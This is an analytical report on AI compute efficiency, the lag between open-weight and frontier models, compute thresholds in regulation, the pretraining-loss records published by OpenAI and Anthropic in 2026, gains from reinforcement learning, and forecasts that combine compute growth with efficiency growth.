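Epoch AI predicted this outcome within weeks of R1's release. It noted that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly, and gave two reasons why efficiency would increase spending. A better method makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same budget yields a better model. Cheaper AI also attracts money that companies now spend on other things, especially human labour.

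The second reason could matter much more in the long run. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output, while computing hardware accounted for about 0.6% when Epoch AI wrote. If AI could replace workers across the economy, spending on compute could in principle rise a hundredfold to match what companies now pay in wages. Epoch AI said this depends on what AI becomes able to do. If progress had stalled at the chatbots of early 2025, the market would eventually have become saturated, and better methods would then have reduced spending.

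The historical record shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that they increase it. Spending might have risen just as fast, or even faster, without them, because a developer with worse methods would have needed more chips to build the same products, if it could have afforded them.

By contrast, Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that most demand for AI chips comes from waste. If a new version of an algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, the old version wasted 90% of its compute. Developers tolerated this waste because they were in a race. A company that can train a model in three months for $100 million, or in eight months for $10 million, may sensibly choose the faster option.

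Trask estimates the remaining waste by comparing a language model to a library. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, like a librarian who reads every book before saying each word. A mixture of experts is like reading only one section, and a better design might read only the right page. Trask guesses, from the number of books in a typical library and in the world, that this could reduce computation by a factor of between 4,000 and 39 million. Removing surplus parameters could reduce it by another factor of 10 to 40, and a small reasoning model that looks up facts elsewhere might almost never need retraining. Multiplied together, these savings come to a factor of between 140,000 and 5.5 billion.

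Those numbers deserve little weight. Trask says they rest on intuition, and the number of books in a library is very weak evidence of how many parameters a model needs. Multiplying separate savings can also exaggerate the total, as the experiments on older transformers showed. The argument also depends on demand staying fixed, but a millionfold fall in cost would make many new uses affordable, and Trask says it would leave a lot of room to train better models.

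Trask's argument about timing is stronger. A data centre takes about two years to build, but developers can adopt a published method within days. Even if demand recovers in the long run, a sudden improvement in efficiency could leave companies with more chips than they need for a while. Trask treats GPT-5, which took less training compute than GPT-4.5, as an early sign of such a change. But OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was rising at the time.

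### Who benefits from better methods

Better methods also affect who can build which models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level with the same budget. Cheaper chips and better algorithms each produce both effects.

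They illustrate this with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, who all want to train a model with some new ability. To put numbers on it, suppose that their budgets are 100, 10 and 1, and that the ability takes 1,000 units of effective compute. Efficiency rises tenfold in each period:

| Period | Large investor | Smaller company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
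| 1 | **1,000** | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | **1,000** | 100 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 10,000 | **1,000** |

The numbers in bold show when each of them first gets the ability. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has 100 times as much effective compute and may have found several newer abilities. The large investor therefore encounters any dangerous ability first, and has limited time to prepare defences before others can reproduce it.

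The example assumes that budgets stay constant and that everybody shares the same methods. But the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and now publish much less about their methods, and both widen their lead. A performance ceiling narrows it. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains there help latecomers much more than leaders.

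### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models are a good test because their developers usually have much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. If the open model must have scored higher than the frontier on that date, the average lag rises to six months.

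Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning in September. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber abilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months according to Epoch AI.

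The lag is longer still on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The difference may arise because developers of open models train harder for the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the measured lag is shorter than the real one.

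These lags are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, which is roughly the gap Epoch AI describes. Both use the same methods, efficiency rises tenfold a year, and both increase their training compute fivefold a year. Effective compute then grows 50-fold a year, so the follower reaches the leader's current level after:

log(10) / log(50) ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months

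If efficiency rises only threefold a year, the lag is about ten months. The leader stays ahead, but the follower reaches each level of performance months later, as we would expect from the access and performance effects together.

Followers can shorten the lag by learning from the leader. Epoch AI considered whether followers could overcome a tenfold compute gap by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or distilling its models. It doubted that the first two would help followers much more than leaders, since leaders have more compute for experiments and can copy open models in return. It guessed that distillation narrows the gap several-fold, but not tenfold. If distillation reduced the gap from tenfold to threefold, the lag in this example would fall from seven months to between three and four.

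The averages also obscure a cycle. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a leading developer jumped ahead, then others worked out how it had done so and closed the gap.

Small models also trail the frontier by only a short time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a model running on a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though perhaps not in everyday use. But running a small model costs much less than training one, and a large developer may have done the training. The lag therefore measures how quickly abilities reach users, not how quickly someone with a small training budget can catch up.

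### Will diminishing returns close the gap?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. They start from a scaling law for loss, where C is effective compute:

L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

Two developers each begin with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better methods multiply it by 2.8. Both developers benefit from this, but only the leader also increases its spending, by 3.57-fold a year. The formula gives these results:

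| Year | Leader's spending relative to the small developer's | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after about three years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps increasing its spending. By then the leader has little loss left to remove, while the small developer still has plenty.

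Their real-world evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models overall. But when the researchers compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. The second comparison is more relevant to their argument, because a rich developer may have trained a model that is cheap to run. They were also unsure whether the argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves, since these models can learn things that human text doesn't contain.

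The most important objection is that a small difference in loss can make a large difference in what a model can do. The same research group addressed this objection in July 2026 in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score, but can persist or keep growing on a measure without one.

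Suppose that a task consists of independent steps and that one error ruins it. A model with an error rate of *e* per step then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/*e* steps.

| | Leader | Small developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now:** error rate per step | 0.1% | 1% | |
| Success on a 10-step task | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| Longest task at 50% success | 690 steps | 69 steps | about 620 steps |
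| **Later:** error rate per step | 0.001% | 0.1% | |
| Success on a 10-step task | 99.99% | 99% | 1 point |
| Longest task at 50% success | 69,000 steps | 690 steps | about 68,000 steps |

Users who need only short tasks done will soon see no reason to pay for the leading developer's model, while those who want to delegate a month of work will see that developer's lead grow.

On a measure with no upper limit, the gap between the leaders and everyone else can close only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index grows much faster than that, rising with the logarithm of compute. So if the leaders' compute keeps growing faster than everyone else's, their lead on that scale should grow too.

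Fogelson and colleagues add several qualifications. In a winner-take-all contest, such as bidding for a contract, even a tiny lead can be decisive. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, which slows other developers but doesn't stop them from catching up on limited measures as long as some shared progress continues. Even on those measures, the gap widens at first, possibly for years, before small developers close in. But the leaders' compute will keep growing this fast only if their revenue can pay for it.

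Models from companies behind the leaders already meet many customers' needs. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. But demand for the best model is likely to last for agents that work for days.

### Legal thresholds in FLOP

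The access effect also weakens laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above that threshold and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at only 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, 10^25 FLOP can train a model as capable as one that would have taken 10^26 the year before. Models as capable as those the threshold first covered can therefore later be trained below it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name progress in algorithms as one of the main difficulties in verifying such limits. To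 keep covering the same level of ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP after one year and 10^23 after two, and each cut would bring in many more developers.

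## What has driven the best models forward since 2022?

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI's models became far more capable while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Most of that progress came from post-training, especially reinforcement learning. In early 2026, the loss started to fall quickly. OpenAI published its loss record on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. But OpenAI didn't publish the training compute behind each model, so outsiders disagree about what caused the fall.

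### OpenAI's loss record

The record appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist that describes pretraining as training a compressor. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because a compression program can give short codes to the tokens predicted as likely and long codes to unlikely ones. Pachocki thinks the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Publishing the record helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki wanted developers to agree on safety limits based partly on loss.

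The record covers 13 base models, meaning models before post-training. OpenAI tested them all on the same code, which it took from its own codebase and kept out of training. These are the main values, as given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the equivalent probabilities added:

| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Average probability of the right token |
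|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

(The average is a geometric mean, *e* raised to the power of minus the loss.)

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, which was much larger, did better than the models just before and after it. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3, and the loss had fallen far by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

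*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The slow line smooths out an uneven path. It falls by less than 0.09 over almost four years, about the size of the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That step took at most about a year, so its pace was at least half that of 2026. The recent fall is therefore very fast compared with the flat years after GPT-4, but much less unusual compared with the period before them.

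### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in compute makes loss fall more slowly every year. Take the formula from the first section, with both exponents at 0.3 and with model size and data growing in balance. It then simplifies to:

L = E + K / C^0.15

C is training compute, E is the floor and K is a constant. If compute grows fivefold a year, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by about 21% a year, so the loss falls by less each year. The table starts from GPT-4's loss and uses two values for the floor, because the true floor for OpenAI's code isn't public.

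| Years after GPT-4 | Loss if the floor is 0.5 | Fall that year | Loss if the floor is 0.7 | Fall that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | – | 0.910 | – |
| 1 | 0.822 | 0.088 | 0.865 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.753 | 0.069 | 0.830 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.699 | 0.054 | 0.802 | 0.028 |

Smooth growth in compute with fixed methods therefore can't produce a sevenfold acceleration. But the flat years look just as odd, since the loss in both columns falls faster than the 0.022 a year that METR found. For the autumn of 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4, the formula gives 0.68 with the lower floor and 0.79 with the higher one, and OpenAI's 0.76 is between them. So 2026 could be a late return to an ordinary trend, though the exponents and floors are only illustrative.

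One likely reason loss stayed flat in those years is that OpenAI used better methods to make its models smaller. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Reaching a similar loss at that size is a large efficiency gain, but a chart of loss over time doesn't show it.

### Anthropic's loss curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, but its values aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

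The main problem is the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token then carries less information and is easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model predicts the text no better.

Suppose OpenAI's tokeniser cuts a file of 4,000 bytes into 1,000 tokens, and a model has a loss of 0.76 on each. The total loss is 760. If another company's tokeniser cuts the same file into 1,300 tokens and its model does exactly as well overall, its loss per token is 760 / 1,300 = 0.58. That model would appear to be far past the 0.68–0.70 level in OpenAI's essay. Dividing by the length of the text instead removes the problem:

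bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models score 0.27 on this measure. OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment isn't hard. A fair comparison would also need a shared test, but Anthropic presumably can't run its models on OpenAI's private code.

### What caused the fall in 2026?

A jump in training compute could explain much of the improvement. By the formula above, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 21 times as much compute if the floor is 0.5. A developer two years behind a trend of fivefold annual growth could increase its compute 25-fold by catching up. If the floor is 0.7, the same fall takes about 4,200 times as much compute. Using 4,200 times GPT-4's compute would occupy the largest data centre of November 2026 for more than four years, so better methods would have to account for most of the improvement.

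The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had both such a gap to close and a backlog of unused methods. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for at least one more. gw calls this account the null hypothesis, without claiming it is certain, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

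This explanation fits the record well, since Spud appeared close to the bend in METR's fit and a backlog explains both the flat years and the fall. It also implies that the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare compute. The internal model's lower loss suggests that this hadn't happened by November.

The effects of more compute and better methods are hard to separate. Patel and Han argue that research on model design has mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, by stopping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. If OpenAI solved such a problem in 2025, it did so with a new method, but much of the benefit would have come from the extra compute that the method allowed it to use.

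A third possibility is that researchers began to find methods faster, perhaps with help from AI. The timing makes this less likely to have caused the initial bend. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that improvements in pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up than those in post-training. Even if the total delay were only three to six months, the work behind a bend in February 2026 would date from the second half of 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. OpenAI's essay says an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably arrive in 2027, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't think it has already happened. AI assistance is a more plausible contributor to the models from later in 2026.

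Some of the bend could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokeniser had a larger vocabulary, so it needed fewer tokens for the same text. If it used 5% fewer on this code, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. That could make progress in the flat years look smaller than it was. The tokeniser change can't explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again.

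The mix of training text matters too. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the share of code as an example of the unglamorous choices that may still produce gains. A developer that trains on more code should get a lower loss on code, whether or not its models improve at anything else. Newer models may also have an advantage because their training data includes more recent programming libraries. If AI wrote some of the test code, models trained on similar AI-written code might predict it better.

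OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Since every model was tested on the same code, chance should affect the differences between models less than their exact scores. But a small set can over-represent one kind of code, which would make a model that is good at that kind look better than it is.

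OpenAI could settle much of this with data it probably already has. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would be the most useful addition.

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| More compute | Old and new models lie on one curve of loss against training FLOP |
| A backlog of methods | New models lie below the old curve, and most of the methods date from 2024 and 2025 |
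| Faster discovery of methods | New models fall further below the old curve each time, using methods that are only months old |
| AI assistance | The same pattern, with records showing that AI systems found or tested the methods |
| More code in training | Loss falls much less on prose than on code |
| A tokeniser change | The bend shrinks or disappears in bits per byte |

OpenAI could also train small models of several sizes with its 2023 methods and its 2026 methods, using equal compute for each comparison. That would directly measure the gain from the newer methods and show whether it depends on scale. Until OpenAI publishes such results, the best explanation is delayed scaling combined with a backlog of methods, because it needs no change in the rate of discovery and also explains the years before 2026.

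### Progress that loss doesn't show

OpenAI's record covers only base models, so it leaves out what post-training adds. The most important addition since 2024 is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, this training might raise that to 80% without changing the base model's loss.

This training produced the reasoning models. According to OpenAI's essay, letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its perplexity, so even the extra compute it uses at inference does not show up in the loss record.

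OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how large the effect can be. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shift slightly as Epoch AI updates it. A table from Epoch AI gives 129 for GPT-4o and 147 for o3. The same table, together with Mowshowitz's reading of the loss record, provides two more pairs:

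| Earlier model | Later model | Change in loss | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Small | 126 → 153 | 27 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o3 (April 2025) | About none | 129 → 147 | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Small | 138 → 159 | 21 |

Ho, Denain and colleagues found that ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 to capability on the scale behind the index, or roughly 9 ECI points. A gain of 18 points is therefore equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in training compute. GPT-4.5, which relied on a much larger base model rather than reasoning, scored only about 9 points more than GPT-4o.

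The conversion is rough, and reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of each gain, because developers also improved other parts of post-training and the later models wrote longer answers. But the pattern holds across three pairs of models, including one in which the earlier model already had an unusually low loss.

Open-weight models allow a check outside OpenAI, since anyone can measure their perplexity. Ivanov studied 19 of them and found that ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as ability at the open-weight frontier. So roughly half of the progress would have happened even if perplexity had stayed the same, and the rest accompanied better prediction. That share is smaller than OpenAI's record suggests for 2023 to 2025. The sample is small, and developers can also train open-weight models on the outputs of closed ones, which may raise their scores more than it improves their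 predictions.

This is also why Kaplan doubts that a limit on loss would be enough to slow AI down. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern, developers who couldn't lower their loss further would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

### The speed-up in the capability index

Reasoning models raised both the level of performance and the pace of progress. Since the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. The best score among models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year. At that slower rate, the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, which came out eleven months later, would have taken three years.

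In a second analysis, Epoch AI looked for the date when the frontier sped up, without sorting models by type. It found that progress rose from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15, starting in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete half the time, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The date and size of the change therefore depend on the method, but in both Epoch AI analyses the rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled or slightly more.

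Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more thoroughly. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a particular date, to each of four measures of ability. They fitted the curves to early data, predicted the results of models from the next six months, and repeated this with more and more of the data. They judged each curve by the accuracy of these predictions rather than its fit to the earlier data.

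Progress sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Overall, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear whether progress settled at a new steady rate or is still speeding up.

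The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a kind of task that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The WeirdML results also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. Still, the three measures that sped up rely heavily on maths and programming, where a program can easily check the answers. Progress on work that is hard to grade may not have sped up as much.

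### Why Ord thinks the gains are costly

Reinforcement learning provides little information per FLOP. In pretraining, 10,000 tokens of text provide 10,000 right answers to learn from. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model has to write 10,000 tokens itself and gets back only one mark, right or wrong. That mark carries hardly any information if the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

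Ord's argument is mainly about what happens afterwards. In his comparison of two Claude models, longer outputs, with up to 30 times as many tokens, accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain on three benchmarks. Someone has to pay for those tokens every time the model answers. If each further gain of the same size needed another 30-fold increase in tokens, an answer that costs 10 cents now would cost $3 after one such step and $90 after two. Gains from reasoning would then run out when customers were no longer willing to pay.

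To test whether this has happened, a comment on the post by Redwood Research proposes checking if inference costs are doubling faster than the length of the tasks that models can do. Redwood's data on agents suggest that they aren't, since successful runs have consistently cost about 3% of what a person would charge. Ord's argument therefore describes the first reasoning models better than it describes later progress.

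### Did each laboratory speed up once?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, argues that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's rather than the whole industry's. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled and its models overtook everyone else's, so its trend became the frontier's trend. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate roughly doubled in late 2025.

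Scores in Epoch AI's table are broadly consistent with the second date. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates depend on only a few models, and the scores have margins of error of several points.

nostalgebraist's explanation is that both companies had the same speed-up, from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic had it later. If AI assistance had caused the second speed-up, it would be a strange coincidence for it to look so much like the first, which came before AI agents could help much with research. The frontier also hasn't doubled its speed twice. Each company sped up once, and the leader changed.

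The timing is the weak point in this explanation, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before Anthropic's trend changed. The explanation works only if Anthropic started reinforcement learning at a modest scale and expanded it much later. That is possible, but public ECI scores can't confirm it.

METR had access to internal data for its 2026 report on Anthropic, and concluded that progress there had sped up to about twice its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but several other causes remain possible. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor.

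dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways to see which explanations the data allow. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, during this period. A one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old rate, fits the scores well. With Mythos left out, the smaller Opus models improved even faster, at about 35 points a year. They would soon overtake the Mythos models at that rate, so dprkay suspects a temporary catch-up, with Opus models learning from Mythos by distillation. dprkay's best guess is that progress for much of 2026 was about 1.5 times as fast as before, and that the doubling is more recent.

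The trend in OpenAI's loss bent sharply in 2026, but the trend in its ECI scores did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that capability scores could diverge from loss because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

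dprkay suggests that the ECI itself may also tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models in response to the benchmarks. If so, a real acceleration might not show up clearly in the index until later.

### Is reinforcement learning a tick or a tock?

Reasoning training at first improved models mostly through better methods rather than more compute. By DeepSeek's figures, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million for V3's final run. It raised the ECI score from 133 to 140. By the conversion above, getting those 7 points from pretraining would have taken about six times as much compute. R1 also writes much longer answers than V3, so some of the cost moved from training to inference.

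Once developers know that the method works, they can use more compute on it, and that is a tick. How expensive the tick is depends on reinforcement learning's share of all training compute. If the share is s, then a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 1 + 9s:

| Share before the increase | Total training compute after a tenfold increase (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 5% | 1.45 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
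| 50% | 5.5 |

When reinforcement learning makes up 1% of training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold with little effect on the total, but at 50% the same increase uses up a whole year of compute growth at the recent fivefold rate. Efficiency estimates that count only pretraining compute treat every gain from reinforcement learning as a better method, even when the developer simply used more compute on an existing one.

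A developer would have to vary one thing at a time to separate the two. Running the same reinforcement learning procedure with ten times the compute measures the tick, and running an old and a new procedure with equal compute measures the tock. Both tests should also fix the number of tokens the finished model may write, because otherwise a gain could come from inference compute instead.

Compute for reinforcement learning may not be able to keep growing much faster than total training compute for much longer. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now very high and may be impossible to double again, which is true if it is above half. From that point, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total, and any faster progress from reinforcement learning has to come from better methods.

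## How do forecasters combine compute growth with efficiency gains?

The effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and better methods are hard to separate even in existing models, so forecasters usually simplify. They multiply growth in training compute by growth in efficiency to get growth in effective compute, then estimate how much more capable the extra effective compute will make models.

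### The standard calculation

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. In orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), the two rates add:

log10(5) + log10(3) = 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOMs a year

Compute supplies 0.70 / 1.18, or 59%, of the growth. The fivefold figure is fairly solid, but the threefold one isn't, and changing it changes the answer a lot:

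| Efficiency growth per year | Growth in effective compute | OOMs per year | Share from compute | Years to gain 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 1.00 | 70% | 4.0 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.18 | 59% | 3.4 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 1.70 | 41% | 2.4 |

Ticks contribute more than tocks in the first two rows of the table and less in the last. Epoch AI's 80% interval for efficiency growth (2-fold to 50-fold) is wider than the table's full range.

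The same uncertainty affects forecasts that convert effective compute into years of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* converts 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of future efficiency gains into 6 to 16 years of progress, assuming effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If it has grown 50-fold a year, those gains would equal only 3.5 to 9.4 years of progress.

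### Turning effective compute into ability

You can't tell what a model can do from a figure for its effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* is named after this problem, which forecasters have tried to get around in several ways.

The oldest method compares computers with the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

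Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned the idea into a detailed model. "TAI" is transformative AI, with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using biological reference points that ranged from the computation a brain does in one lifetime to the computation all animal brains did over evolution. Cotra put most of the weight on neural networks about as powerful as a brain, trained on tasks that take anything from seconds to years. The model then gave, for each year, the probability that somebody could afford enough effective compute.

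Cotra assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. After 2025, effective compute would therefore grow by about:

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5-fold a year

The result was a median date of about 2050.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements but added partial automation. In its central scenario, a model trained with 10^32 effective FLOP (measured in 2020 terms) could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by value, and one trained with 10^36 could do all of them. The evidence for this gap of 4 orders of magnitude was thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that closing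 the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which suggests about 5 orders of magnitude. Comparing animals and people with different brain sizes suggested about 2. Anything from 1 to 8 seemed plausible.

Once investors recognised AI's potential, effective compute would grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, with growth slowing to 0.4 when the largest training run could no longer use a growing share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, growing by 4 OOMs would take eight years. Allowing for AI to speed up research and economic growth along the way cut this to about five years, and the median across many simulations was three years. The median date for full automation was 2043.

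Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used past language models as the reference instead. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he estimated that compute growth and efficiency gains each add about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Together they had added 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he compared the resulting improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027 to bring a similar improvement, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could then do the work of an AI researcher.

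Aschenbrenner's best guess was that effective compute would grow by 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in four years. Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year from compute and 0.5 from efficiency gives only 4, so the fifth requires compute to grow faster than its trend. He illustrated 5 OOMs by suggesting that in 2027 a leading developer could train a model like GPT-4 in a minute, if the original took three months (about 130,000 minutes).

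Aschenbrenner treated "unhobbling" separately, by which he meant removing obvious limits on what a trained model can do, for instance by letting it reason before answering or use a computer. He expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents, but gave it no separate figure in his total of orders of magnitude.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI did not use a separate rate for efficiency gains. It argued that the most important new methods are those that let developers use more compute, so compute alone can guide the forecast. At 4 to 5 times a year, compute grows by a factor of at least 4^5, or about 1,000, over five years. Epoch AI then extrapolated benchmarks that had already begun to improve with scale. This forecast is a minimum because it leaves out abilities that haven't started to improve yet.

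Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, forecast loss and left the step to ability out. The model holds a developer's electricity use constant and lets efficiency double γ times a year. After t years, loss as a fraction of its starting value is:

R(t) = [1 + (2^(γt) − 1) / (γ × ln 2)]^(−κ)

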